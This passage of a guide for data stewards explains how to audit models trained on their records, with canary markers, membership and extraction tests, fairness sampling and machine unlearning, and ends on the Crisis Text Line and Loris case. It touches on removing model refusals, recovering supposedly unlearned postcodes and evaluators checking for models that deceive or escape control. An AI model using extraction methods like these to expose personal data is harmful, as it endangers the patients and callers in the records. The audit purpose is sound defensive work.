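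A steward can prepare for an audit before it hands over any records. The sickle cell charity could pick 100 of its 2,500 records at random and keep them out of every training run. If the company started from an open model such as gpt-oss, the expert could use the original model as the reference and compare the 100 held-back records with 100 similar ones that the company received. This reduces the charity's training data by 4%, but nobody could set up the same comparison after the company had received all the records.

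Most of these tests fail if a developer has another model paraphrase the notes before training. The sensitive facts may survive although the wording no longer matches, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out.

### Planting marker records

An ordinary membership test also has a weakness in court. To show that a positive result is unlikely to be a fluke, the steward must know how often the test flags records when the developer did not use them, and it usually can't find this out for someone else's model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) discusses this problem.

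Marker records, which researchers call canaries, get round this problem. The charity writes an invented administrative note containing a ten-digit reference number, makes 1,000 versions that differ only in the number, and adds one, chosen at random, to the real records. After training, the expert calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 numbers. If the developer never used the records, the chosen number is equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first by chance only once in 1,000 tries. The expert needs no reference model. If a chatbot can be led to produce the number itself, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

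A single copy of a marker will rarely leave a detectable trace in a model, so the charity should use several markers and plant several copies of each. It should put them in administrative text, because an invented patient with an odd medical history could teach the model something false. The contract should disclose that markers exist without identifying them. The charity could leave a sealed, dated list of the markers with a solicitor to show that it did not choose them after testing the model. Giving each developer different markers would also show whose copy leaked, as UK Biobank's participant codes did.

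A developer that removes repeated or strange-looking text may accidentally delete markers, so finding no trace of a marker does not show that the developer left the records out.

### Can someone get the records out?

People may be able to extract records from a model even if it was trained on them lawfully. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily someone could extract it. A steward therefore has to test for extraction separately.

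The steward is well placed to test whether a model has memorised records because it has the originals. An expert gives the model the first half of a helpline transcript and checks whether the continuation matches the real second half. With a model that predicts medical events, the expert enters the start of a patient's history and looks for rare details that the model should not be able to guess. The model may still infer some of these details from general medical patterns, so the expert runs the same test on records held back from training. If the model supplies a rare detail for 30 of 1,000 patients in the training data and 4 of 1,000 patients whose records were held back, about 26 of the 30 probably come from memory.

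Testing only a sample of records can miss many that the model would reveal. If an expert tries 300 transcripts and recovers none, as many as 1% could still be recoverable, or 500 chats in a collection of 50,000. Such a test usually takes little computing time, so the expert should try every record, with several different openings for each.

The expert should also imitate the people most likely to look for someone in the records. For a helpline, that could be a former partner who knows a caller's town, job and children's ages. The helpline could plant an invented caller's chat in the training data as a marker. A volunteer could then write down what a former partner would know about that caller and try to get the other details from the model.

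Commercial chatbots often refuse to repeat personal details. A refusal shows what an ordinary user would see, but the details may still be in the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can try to train the refusals away. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version as well as the final one. A steward should also ask for a version without filters.

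### Does it serve the people in the records?

The sickle cell charity most wants to know whether the model works less well for some of its patients than for others. It can test this using only queries to the model and the patients' true outcomes, but finding enough patients is difficult.

Say the model misses 10% of severe attacks in men and 15% in women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap, the charity needs this many cases in each group:

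n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 683

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracket measures how much the results vary by luck. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps take many more cases to detect. Detecting a gap between 10% and 20% takes 197 cases per group, compared with 59 for a gap between 10% and 30%.

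The charity can measure how often a model misses severe attacks only in patients who have them. If 500 of its 2,500 patients have a severe attack in a year, and half of them are women, it would take nearly three years to collect 683 women. Repeat attacks in one woman add less information than attacks in different women, because the model will tend to repeat its mistakes about her. The test patients must also stay out of the training data, so each patient saved for testing makes the model a little worse. The comparison is impossible for a form of the disease that affects 40 patients.

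A small test can do harm if people read it carelessly. With 60 men and 60 women, the charity would miss the gap between error rates of 10% and 15% about 87% of the time, and the company could then report "no significant difference". The charity should insist on seeing the range of plausible error rates. If the model misses 9 of 60 attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 26%, which shows readers how little the test has settled. The charity should also choose the groups in advance, because an expert who compares 20 pairs of groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm.

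Small groups have other options:

- They can pool test cases with other clinics, or with a patients' association in another country, if the disease and the treatment are similar.
- They can write their own cases when the model answers questions or makes pictures. The disability experts in Choksi and colleagues' study could judge images from 662 prompts because prompts, unlike severe attacks, are unlimited.
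- They can change one detail at a time. An expert takes 200 notes, alters only the patient's ethnicity, and compares the model's advice on each pair. If 12 answers change and all 12 now recommend less pain relief, luck is a very poor explanation (about 1 in 4,000). This shows that the model reacts to ethnicity, but not which answer was right.
- They can read every failure. Three patients who go through nine missed attacks may notice that the model had ignored the same early symptom each time.

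Testing the model alone will not show how people use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, was writing about AI laboratories' own systems, but the argument also applies to hospitals. If doctors start to doubt patients with a low predicted risk, the hospital's data on who received pain relief and how long they waited will show it. The charity should ask the three hospitals for those figures from before and after they start using the model.

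Who tests the model also matters. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries and irrigation systems. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who monitored users tended to be users themselves or answerable to them. On that principle, the charity's patient committee should decide which errors count as serious and receive the expert's report directly.

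### The archive recordings lent to Te Hiku Media

One New Zealand agreement included a test of this kind in its conditions for using the records. The national broadcaster, RNZ, has decades of old Māori-language radio, which the audiovisual archive Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision looks after. Te Hiku Media wanted to use some of it to train its tools on more dialects.

RNZ and Te Hiku Media signed an outline agreement in December 2023, and Ngā Taonga then consulted Māori in an online meeting and in talks with individuals and tribes. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) announced the result the following September. RNZ had shared its archive with other media before, but never to develop AI tools. The three organisations agreed that nobody would make money from access to the recordings, that RNZ would supply only unrestricted material it had already broadcast, and that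 Te Hiku could not rebroadcast or reuse it in ways they had not agreed. They also agreed on a review of the tools to check that they handled dialects better and transcribed accurately, "in particular for names no longer in use".

People who know the records should help to choose the test, because an expert who tests only overall accuracy can miss the errors that matter most. At 92% accuracy, Te Hiku's tools get about eight words in every hundred wrong. If old names make up two words in every hundred, a tool could get all of them wrong and still score 92%. For a family listening to a great-grandparent, those names may be the most important words in the recording.

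The published conditions do not set a date or a pass mark for the review, name a reviewer, require anyone to publish the result, or include any consequence if the tools do badly. These conditions may be enough between organisations that trust one another and share an aim. A charity dealing with a company should add the missing terms, and also say what happens to the recordings if the model fails.

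### The Choral Data Trust

Serpentine's Choral Data Trust was better prepared than most data stewards could afford to be, but an audit would still be of little use to its fifteen choirs. Outside partners could train their own models on the singing recorded for *The Call*, the exhibition by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst.

The choirs know what they recorded, so an expert could test whether a particular model had learned from it. But they agreed to the training, so they would learn nothing new from a positive result. It would help them more to know who has the models now and how those people use them. The partners have that information in their files, and the choirs have no say over the models if they dislike what they find.

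Existing outside checks do not close the gap that Perry and colleagues found between consent to training and control of the model. Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models, checks whether a developer licensed its training data, but its certificate does not cover who may adapt the model later.

Perry and colleagues see one advantage in small collections. When a collection records who made each item, people can still work out whose work a model was trained on, which is impossible for a model trained on text scraped from the web. This is harder with merged models, which may combine several models with different origins. A choir or charity that wants to keep this advantage should require every partner to record which earlier models went into each new one. It should also reserve the power to switch a model off, so that it can act on what an audit finds.

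### Rights to inspect

The steward's strongest right to inspect usually comes from its contract. European and UK data protection law can add a second. If the company trains the model only on the charity's instructions, the charity is the data controller and the company is a "processor". The law requires their contract to let the charity audit the company, including by inspection. If the company decides what to do with the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller itself and the charity loses this legal right. A company that plans to sell the model will probably be a controller for at least part of the work, so the lawyers should settle each party's role before anyone signs.

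Individuals' right of access under the GDPR works well for files, but a developer holding only weights may reply that it can't tell which patient is which, or that the weights contain no personal data. European regulators decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that whether it is depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. An extraction test that recovers even a few records would therefore strengthen a patient's claim as well as alarm the steward. Complaining to the regulator is free, and the regulator can demand documents that neither the patient nor the charity could get. But the regulator may take a long time and publish little, as happened with Foresight.

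The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template asks developers to list the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, but lets them describe private collections in quite general terms. A charity that reads "licensed data from third parties" can't tell whether that includes its case notes. The requirement doesn't cover a model that only predicts pain attacks, because it isn't general-purpose. Small adaptations of a general-purpose model, such as a LoRA adapter, fall below the Commission's threshold for requiring a summary from the adapter's developer.

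Voluntary disclosure has been no more precise. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had named public internet data, data from partners, and data from its users and human trainers. A steward can learn from such summaries where to start asking questions, but little more.

### The access that AI companies gave evaluators in 2026

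Outside evaluators of the largest models gained much better access during 2026. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol online under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

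Even when auditors have good access, the public may see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

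OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they may see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the scheme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed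 the choice of assessors but also judged the access much more restrictive than promised.

No charity could expect this from a large laboratory. The evaluators mainly look for models that deceive or escape control, and nobody has asked them to search the training data for a clinic's notes. A helpline that suspects a chatbot was trained on its transcripts can only query the chatbot, read a vague public summary of the training data and complain to the regulator.

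By contrast, when the developer is a small company and the model runs on the charity's own computers, the charity has every version of the weights and a log of every query, and nobody can redact them. This is more access than METR has, though to a much simpler model.

It can also borrow terms from these agreements for its expert. The company should not be able to veto the report, and should be able to remove only the things on a short list. The expert should be free to describe what the company removed. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent of the company they assess and hold no shares in it. If the company pays for the audit, as the sickle cell charity's draft agreement provides, the charity should choose the expert. The fee should come from a deposit that the company can't withhold after a bad report.

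### What a steward can do alone

A small steward can run several checks with little specialist help. Its staff can prompt the model to complete the steward's records, collect cases where the model failed someone, and compare hashes if the company provides a list. They can also hold back records and plant markers using a spreadsheet and coin tosses, although a statistician should spend an hour reviewing the plan.

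The data holder needs a partner for any test that uses the model's weights. A university department or the host of a secure data environment could run the membership and extraction tests, and some hosts already run attacks on models before releasing them. Comparing error rates between groups usually also requires patients from other clinics.

Some audits are impossible however much the steward spends. It can't show that a large commercial model learned from a particular person's record, except in the rare case where the model repeats something only that record contained. It can't usefully compare the error rate for a group of 40 patients with everyone else's unless the gap is very large. It also can't test a copy of the model that it doesn't know exists.

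A steward needs few resources to hold back some records and plant markers in the data, but it has to do both before the first transfer. Otherwise, an expert can make only the comparisons that the developer's data allows.

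## Handling withdrawal after a model has been trained

Suppose one of the sickle cell charity's 2,500 patients asks to leave eight months after the company trained its model. She may only want nobody to use her record again, or she may also want everyone with a copy to delete it, or the model to lose whatever it learned from her. Or she may dislike what doctors do with the model and want the charity to switch it off. The charity should ask which she means, because a form with a single box marked "withdraw" could leave her thinking she has got all four.

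### What the law requires

| What she wants undone | What the GDPR requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Future use of her record | A controller that relied on her consent must stop. If it relied on another ground, she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons | A research exemption may let it continue if stopping would seriously harm the study |
| Copies held by others | The controller must tell everyone to whom it gave the record that it has erased it | The duty lapses if telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
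| What the model retains | The controller must erase any personal data in the weights, unless it has a ground for keeping them | An anonymous model contains no personal data, so she has no claim on it |
| The model itself | Nothing, if the training was lawful | After unlawful training, a regulator can order deletion |

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. If the company trained its model lawfully on her record, the training remains lawful after she leaves.

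Deleting a person's record from the dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) argues that the right to erasure still applies to the model, because people have extracted accurate addresses and phone numbers from a trained model.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous. Regulators should consider whether anyone could single out a person, as well as the risk of extraction, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*. The opinion also covers models trained unlawfully. People can then demand erasure, and regulators can order it without a request (Velli, 2024). Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024)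 lists the possible orders, which go as far as deleting the whole dataset or the model. Orders must be proportionate, and regulators can consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A developer that can cheaply retrain without the disputed records therefore has a better chance of keeping its product.

The EDPB's opinion helps patients less if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the unlawful training should not then affect the lawfulness of using the model. Even if patients won a ruling that the developer had misused their notes, it could still sell the model. The opinion does not bind the UK regulator.

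In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell outside companies to do the same.

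The FTC's orders to delete models punished companies for breaking the law. The agency would not order deletion just because a patient had changed her mind, and it has little power over non-profits. If a steward wants a patient's withdrawal to affect a lawfully trained model, it has to put that in its contract with the developer.

### How stewards handle withdrawal now

UK Biobank offers its volunteers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", staff stop writing to the volunteer but continue to collect their health records. Under "no further access", staff collect nothing new, but researchers can still use the information and samples already collected. Under "no further use", UK Biobank destroys the volunteer's information and samples.

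Few people use any of these withdrawal options. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) lists about 10,000 requests for no further contact and about 2,000 full withdrawals among 500,000 volunteers. By 22 May 2026, 276 people had asked to leave after the breach. Most of the confirmed withdrawals were for no further use. Nine people had changed their minds and 109 had not yet decided.

medConfidential complains that UK Biobank hides the withdrawal form behind its helpline. UK Biobank's staff offer an explanation before people decide, but act at once if someone's wishes are clear. Offering an explanation is reasonable, but nobody should have to talk to staff in order to leave. A steward can put the form on its website and the explanation beside it.

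For years, UK Biobank emailed researchers lists of participants who had withdrawn and relied on the researchers to remove them. Odebeatu, a researcher who had not received the email, asked on UK Biobank's forum how to find these participants in data already on the platform. Another user replied that the platform left them out when it released data but could not remove them afterwards.

UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes a stricter system that began on 1 April 2026. Researchers get at least two weeks' notice before they lose access to files containing the withdrawn participant's data, and they regain access by accepting an updated version. The system has had little use because the breach closed the platform three weeks later.

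Removing a person's records from a dataset does not change a model already trained on them. Under UK Biobank's rules on AI, researchers own the weights they train on volunteers' records, but must return them to the charity, which can give them to other researchers. The rules do not cover retraining after a withdrawal. The records of a volunteer who chose "no further use" could therefore still slightly influence models that UK Biobank passes on. Our Future Health, another large British health study, at least warns people in *How can I leave the programme?* that full withdrawal cannot remove their data from past research.

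An email from UK Biobank prompted some of the earliest research on handling withdrawal after a model has been trained. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the email, a notice that some volunteers no longer wanted researchers to use their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of models on the collection.

### Retraining without the record

Ginart and colleagues defined deletion strictly, requiring the resulting model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the record. If A is the training procedure, D the records and D₋ᵢ the records without patient i, deletion must produce models with the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ). The definition refers to a distribution because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same records give different weights.

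Training a new model without the patient's record meets this definition automatically. The charity can't subtract her contribution from the old model, because each training step starts from weights that earlier records have changed. Without her record, every step after the one that used it would have been slightly different.

Whether retraining is practical depends on the model. In one 2025 project, training a fairly small general language model with 7 billion weights took 512 high-end chips three days, which is about four years of computing on one chip. A model trained only on 2,500 patient histories might take a night on one machine. If the company trained a LoRA adapter on top of an open model, it can discard the adapter and train another without her record. The open model needs no change because it never learned from the charity's records.

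For a small steward, testing a retrained model will probably cost more than training it. The retrained model will give other patients slightly different predictions, so the charity has to repeat its audit before doctors use it. Processing withdrawals together and retraining every six months therefore makes sense. This also protects privacy, because someone who could compare the model before and after a single withdrawal might learn something about the patient who left.

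The charity must then delete the old weights, including backups, so it cannot keep every version as evidence in case of a leak. Instead, the charity could keep the old model's outputs for a few thousand invented patients, which would help an expert recognise a leaked copy.

Simpler models are easier to correct. A linear model adds up a patient's risk factors with a fixed weight for each, and a short calculation can remove one record from it exactly. For clustering, which sorts similar patients into groups, Ginart and colleagues found a way to delete records that was on average more than 100 times faster than running the method again. If a simple model predicts pain attacks nearly as well as a complex one, the charity should prefer the simple one.

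### Training in separate shards

When full retraining costs too much, a developer can limit how much of the model each record affects. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, called their method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the records at random into equal groups, called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing anything between the models.
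3. Within each shard, add the records in slices, and save the weights before adding each slice.
4. To make a prediction, ask every model and take a vote or an average.
5. When someone leaves, retrain only the model for her shard, starting from the weights saved before her slice.

Suppose there are 20 shards and 10 people leave. One person's record has a 1 in 20 chance of being in a particular shard, so it misses that shard with probability 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. All 10 records miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the developer must retrain that shard's model with probability 0.40. With 20 shards, the average number to retrain is

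S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ) = 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

where S is the number of shards and k the number of people who leave. The developer retrains about 8 of the 20 models, or 40% of the original training cost, ignoring the further saving from slices. If it retrained after each departure instead of handling all 10 together, it would pay 10 × 5% = 50%.

The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. With 60 withdrawals, 19 out of 20 shards need retraining on average. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once requests reach about three times the number of shards. Using more shards helps, but then each model learns from fewer records.

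That makes sharding a poor choice for the sickle cell charity. With 20 shards, each model would learn from 125 patients, about 25 of whom have a severe attack in a given year. With 100 shards, handling 10 withdrawals would require less than 10% of the original training, but each model would learn from 25 patients, about five of whom have a severe attack in a given year. The charity would do better to retrain one model on all the remaining patients.

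Bourtoule and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, they handled eight withdrawals from a set of shopping records 4.6 times faster than by retraining fully, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On a much harder task, recognising 1,000 kinds of object in photographs, the process was only 1.4 times faster for 39 withdrawals, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model that already recognised images cut that loss to about two points.

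Developers can further reduce retraining by grouping the records most likely to be withdrawn. For example, a steward that asks young people to renew their consent at 16 could put all the children's records in one or two shards.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that even partial retraining is too expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights, and that a developer can't add shards after training and deploying a model. The steward therefore has to ask for shards before training starts.

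### Changing the weights without retraining

Most recent research on machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence by adjusting the finished model. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step by changing the model's weights to increase its error on that record. A penalty limits changes in how the model handles a sample of other records. This takes far less computing than retraining, but the result only approximates a model that was never trained on the record.

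Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning methods really remove personal details. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained a language model until it had memorised these details. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the people's details from the model. After one method, the model typically answered questions about a postcode with nonsense.

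Gradient ascent left the postcodes in the weights. It had pushed the correct characters down to the lowest probabilities, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by allowing only letters and digits and choosing the least likely one at each step. An outsider would need the weights, or a service that reports the probability of every character, to do the same. Hu and colleagues add that filtering questions or answers without changing the weights does not remove anything from the model.

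The model in this experiment was deliberately trained to memorise every detail, using four rewordings of each question. A model would usually retain much less of a clinic note that appeared once in training. But memorised details are the ones that most need removing, and the experiment shows that a chatbot may still hold them even when it fails to answer questions about them.

Removed material can also return when someone trains the model further. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that 16 unlearned versions of four models regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the removed subject. Three other versions of one of those models regained almost nothing, but only because unlearning had wrecked the whole model. In *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), researchers could predict which models would recover most, but their predictions of which facts would come back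 were close to random. A steward therefore could not tell a particular patient that her details would stay out. The paper's results suggest that unlearning often blocks a shared route to the facts without erasing them.

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and earlier work found that rounding can restore removed knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describe methods that largely prevent this. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, rounding had recovered little of the personal information, while choosing the least likely characters recovered a great deal, so an unlearned model that passes one test can still fail another.

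Some requests also cover more than a single record. A patient's diagnosis may appear in her sister's notes or in a newspaper, so the model could output it even if it was never trained on her file. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such requests need an explicit target and a way to judge success. The steward should promise to remove her record, which it can identify, but not that the model will retain no information about her.

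### Models with removable parts

Developers can also build a model so that each data owner's contribution sits in a separate part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture of experts, a model containing several parallel modules and a router that chooses which of them process each word. The developer first trains a 7-billion-weight model on public text. Data owners then each train a new module on their own computers, while the shared weights stay frozen. They send the developer only their modules and router settings, which the developer combines. To remove an owner, the developer deletes that owner's module and its line in the router, since no other part of the model was trained on the owner's data.

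Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, mathematics and computer code. The combined model averaged 52.4 across their tests, against 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news module, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

The developer can optionally tune the router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data, but this slightly weakens the separation and might leave a faint trace after removal. Skipping this step lowered the average score by only about one point, so a steward should ask the developer to leave it out.

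The owner still hands over weights trained on its records. When the researchers prompted the combined model with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not trained on them. For sensitive records, they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that this does not delete a record, because the record still has a small influence on the model.

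Each FlexOlmo owner also trained on 50 billion words or parts of words, far more than 2,500 patient histories contain. A small steward is more likely to use a separate LoRA adapter for each hospital, which gives a similar result. If one patient withdraws, the steward still has to retrain the adapter that was trained on her record.

Later designs make removal less complete. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that frozen shared weights limited the modules during the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason. They let each module's training change the shared weights, then averaged the changed versions. Deleting a module would probably leave some of its influence in that average. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping such an average only where nobody needs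 perfect unlearning. Before accepting a promise that its module can be removed, a steward should ask which weights outside the module changed during training.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a model with a full version for authorised users and a public version without certain modules. A steward might one day use this design for patients who accept training but refuse publication. The researchers tested it on hazardous knowledge, not personal records, and removing the modules was not enough without a further round of unlearning.

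### When the weights have left

All these methods change only the copy that the developer or steward holds. Suppose an insurer had obtained the 20 sharded models before the 10 people left. After the developer retrains eight of them, the insurer still has the original 20. If it also obtained the retrained models, it could compare the two sets and look for differences that reveal something about the people who left.

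When a charity's records are used to fine-tune a company's model, the company can keep what the model learned from them in a separate adapter, and delete the adapter if a patient withdraws. If it merges the adapter into its main model and trains further on other customers' data, removing the records' influence means going back to the version before the merge and repeating all the training since. The company is unlikely to do that for one patient. The contract should therefore forbid merging and require the company to keep the earlier version for as long as it uses the adapter.

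### When a community leaves at once

The Havasupai got their blood samples back, but this would not have changed any model that researchers had trained on the tribe's genetic data. The GDPR gives rights of withdrawal to individuals, so a tribe or patients' association generally needs a contract that lets it withdraw as a group.

The amount of retraining also depends on how the developer arranged the data. Suppose 300 of the charity's 2,500 patients belong to one community and decide to leave together. If their records are spread at random over 20 shards, all 20 models will almost certainly need retraining. If the developer had put those records in three shards of their own, it could drop the three models trained on them immediately and retrain nothing.

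The remaining model would then have learned nothing from that community and might work worse for its members, but doctors could still use it on them. A community that leaves should therefore be able to demand that the model no longer learns from its records, that nobody uses the model on its members, or both.

Removable modules could restore some of the bargaining power that Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees lose once training ends, because a group could still make the product worse by removing its module. This works only if the group runs the combined model itself or can force whoever runs it to delete the module.

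The contract also has to settle who can decide on withdrawal. A small panel should be able to stop new training and new copies immediately, since the delay does little harm. Switching off a model that doctors already rely on is more serious, and should need a members' vote and perhaps three months' notice. If the group's decision binds everyone, some members will lose a tool they wanted to keep, so members should know about that rule before they join.

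### A promise the steward can keep

The charity's consent form told patients that it could not take out what the model had already learned. If the charity keeps the weights and budgets for regular retraining, it can offer more:

> You can leave at any time, without giving a reason, through our website, in writing or by phone. Leaving will not affect your care. Within five working days we will stop using your record. We will ask everyone we gave a copy to delete it, and tell you who has not confirmed. The model we use now will keep some of what it learned from your record. Every March and September we train a new model without the records of people who have left. We test it, delete the old one and write to you. If we cannot do this within a year of your leaving, we will switch the old model off. We have not given the model to anyone else, but if someone steals a copy, we cannot change that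 copy. We also cannot undo research that people have already published.

The year's limit gives the charity time to fix a new model that fails its tests. A steward that has published its weights can't promise any of this for the copies other people hold. It would have to replace the last two paragraphs, and show people the new wording before they agree to training:

> We have published the model, and other people have copies. If you leave, we will not use your record again, but we cannot change those copies or get them back.

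## Paying for the steward and sharing the benefits

The sickle cell charity has to pay for its patient committee, its server, regular retraining and a yearly audit. The company that wants the model is the most likely to cover these costs, so the charity would depend on the company it has to police. It might hesitate to refuse a proposal or switch off a model if that meant losing next year's budget. The board of an American helpline misjudged this conflict despite being careful.

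### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a non-profit whose volunteers have answered text messages from people in crisis since 2013. The service is free, so it needs money from elsewhere. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, described the search for funding in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). Foundations wanted the charity to find other sources of income. The board considered billing health insurers, but many texters had no insurance, and the insurers really wanted the data. Other groups offered to buy the data outright, and the board refused. Big technology companies sent people in crisis to the helpline but paid little or nothing towards the cost.

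Crisis Text Line raised $2.6 million in contributions in 2017 and spent $10.8 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements With Supplementary Information* (2020), but it was also drawing on grants promised in earlier years. It ended the year with net assets of $20.8 million, nearly two years' costs, so it was not about to run out of money. Its main weakness was its dependence on a few donors, three of whom supplied 68% of its income in 2018.

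Volunteers had told the board that their training also helped them at work, and the charity's founder proposed selling something similar to companies. The board thought this would distract the charity, so it let the founder start a separate company, Loris.ai, to build software for customer service staff. By the end of 2018 Loris had issued 8.5 million shares. The charity held 62%, its chief executive held 8%, and investors who had put in $2 million held the rest.

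Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, set out the timeline in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024). In 2016 the charity's website told researchers that there would be no commercial use of the conversations, "Never ever ever". That promise had disappeared by 29 July 2017, a month before the grant that paid for sharing data with researchers ended. The timing doesn't prove that money drove the change. Loris was created in November 2017, and the charity licensed its conversations to the company on 10 January 2018. The same person was chief executive of both.

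The board refused Loris full access to the charity's systems. Loris instead got controlled access, on terms like those for researchers, to conversations from which software had removed names and other identifying details. It used them to develop AI that helps customer service staff judge a customer's mood. In August 2021 Loris was still advertising that its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

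The helpline told texters about data sharing through an automatic reply to their first message, which linked to its terms, and treated anyone who kept texting as having agreed. boyd knew that nobody would read the terms and did not regard them as consent. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers whether they would keep texting if the reply said that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build customer service tools.

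Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Three days later, in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity announced that it had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked the company to delete the data. It added that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

### The defence, the critics and boyd's account

In its first response, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, Crisis Text Line stressed that it had removed identifying details and that Loris would make customer support more humane. Its current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the relationship was public, that the charity has never made money from identifiable data, and that it gained nothing financially from Loris.

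EPIC (2022), an American privacy organisation, replied that commercial use of such messages was wrong however well the charity had cleaned them. The charity had quoted EPIC's earlier description of it as "a model steward of personal data", but EPIC said that it had been writing about sharing with academics, without any technical review and without knowing about Loris. Reierson pointed out that the data contained the volunteers' words as well as the texters', and that the charity did not publish specific terms for volunteers until October 2022.

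In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (2025), Gunther Eysenbach suggests that Crisis Text Line's main mistake was to rule out commercial sharing and then change course. Eysenbach edits the journal that had published the charity's guidelines for sharing data with academics. The charity had an outside ethics committee to review research proposals, but apparently did not consult it about Loris.

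The critics have the better case. The charity's defence is mostly about whether anyone could identify a texter, and boyd accepts that this might still be possible after the cleaning. But the critics' main complaint was that a company had made a product from what people said when they asked for help, and better cleaning would not have changed that. The fact that the charity made no money does not help its case much, because the hope of making some was one of the board's reasons for agreeing.

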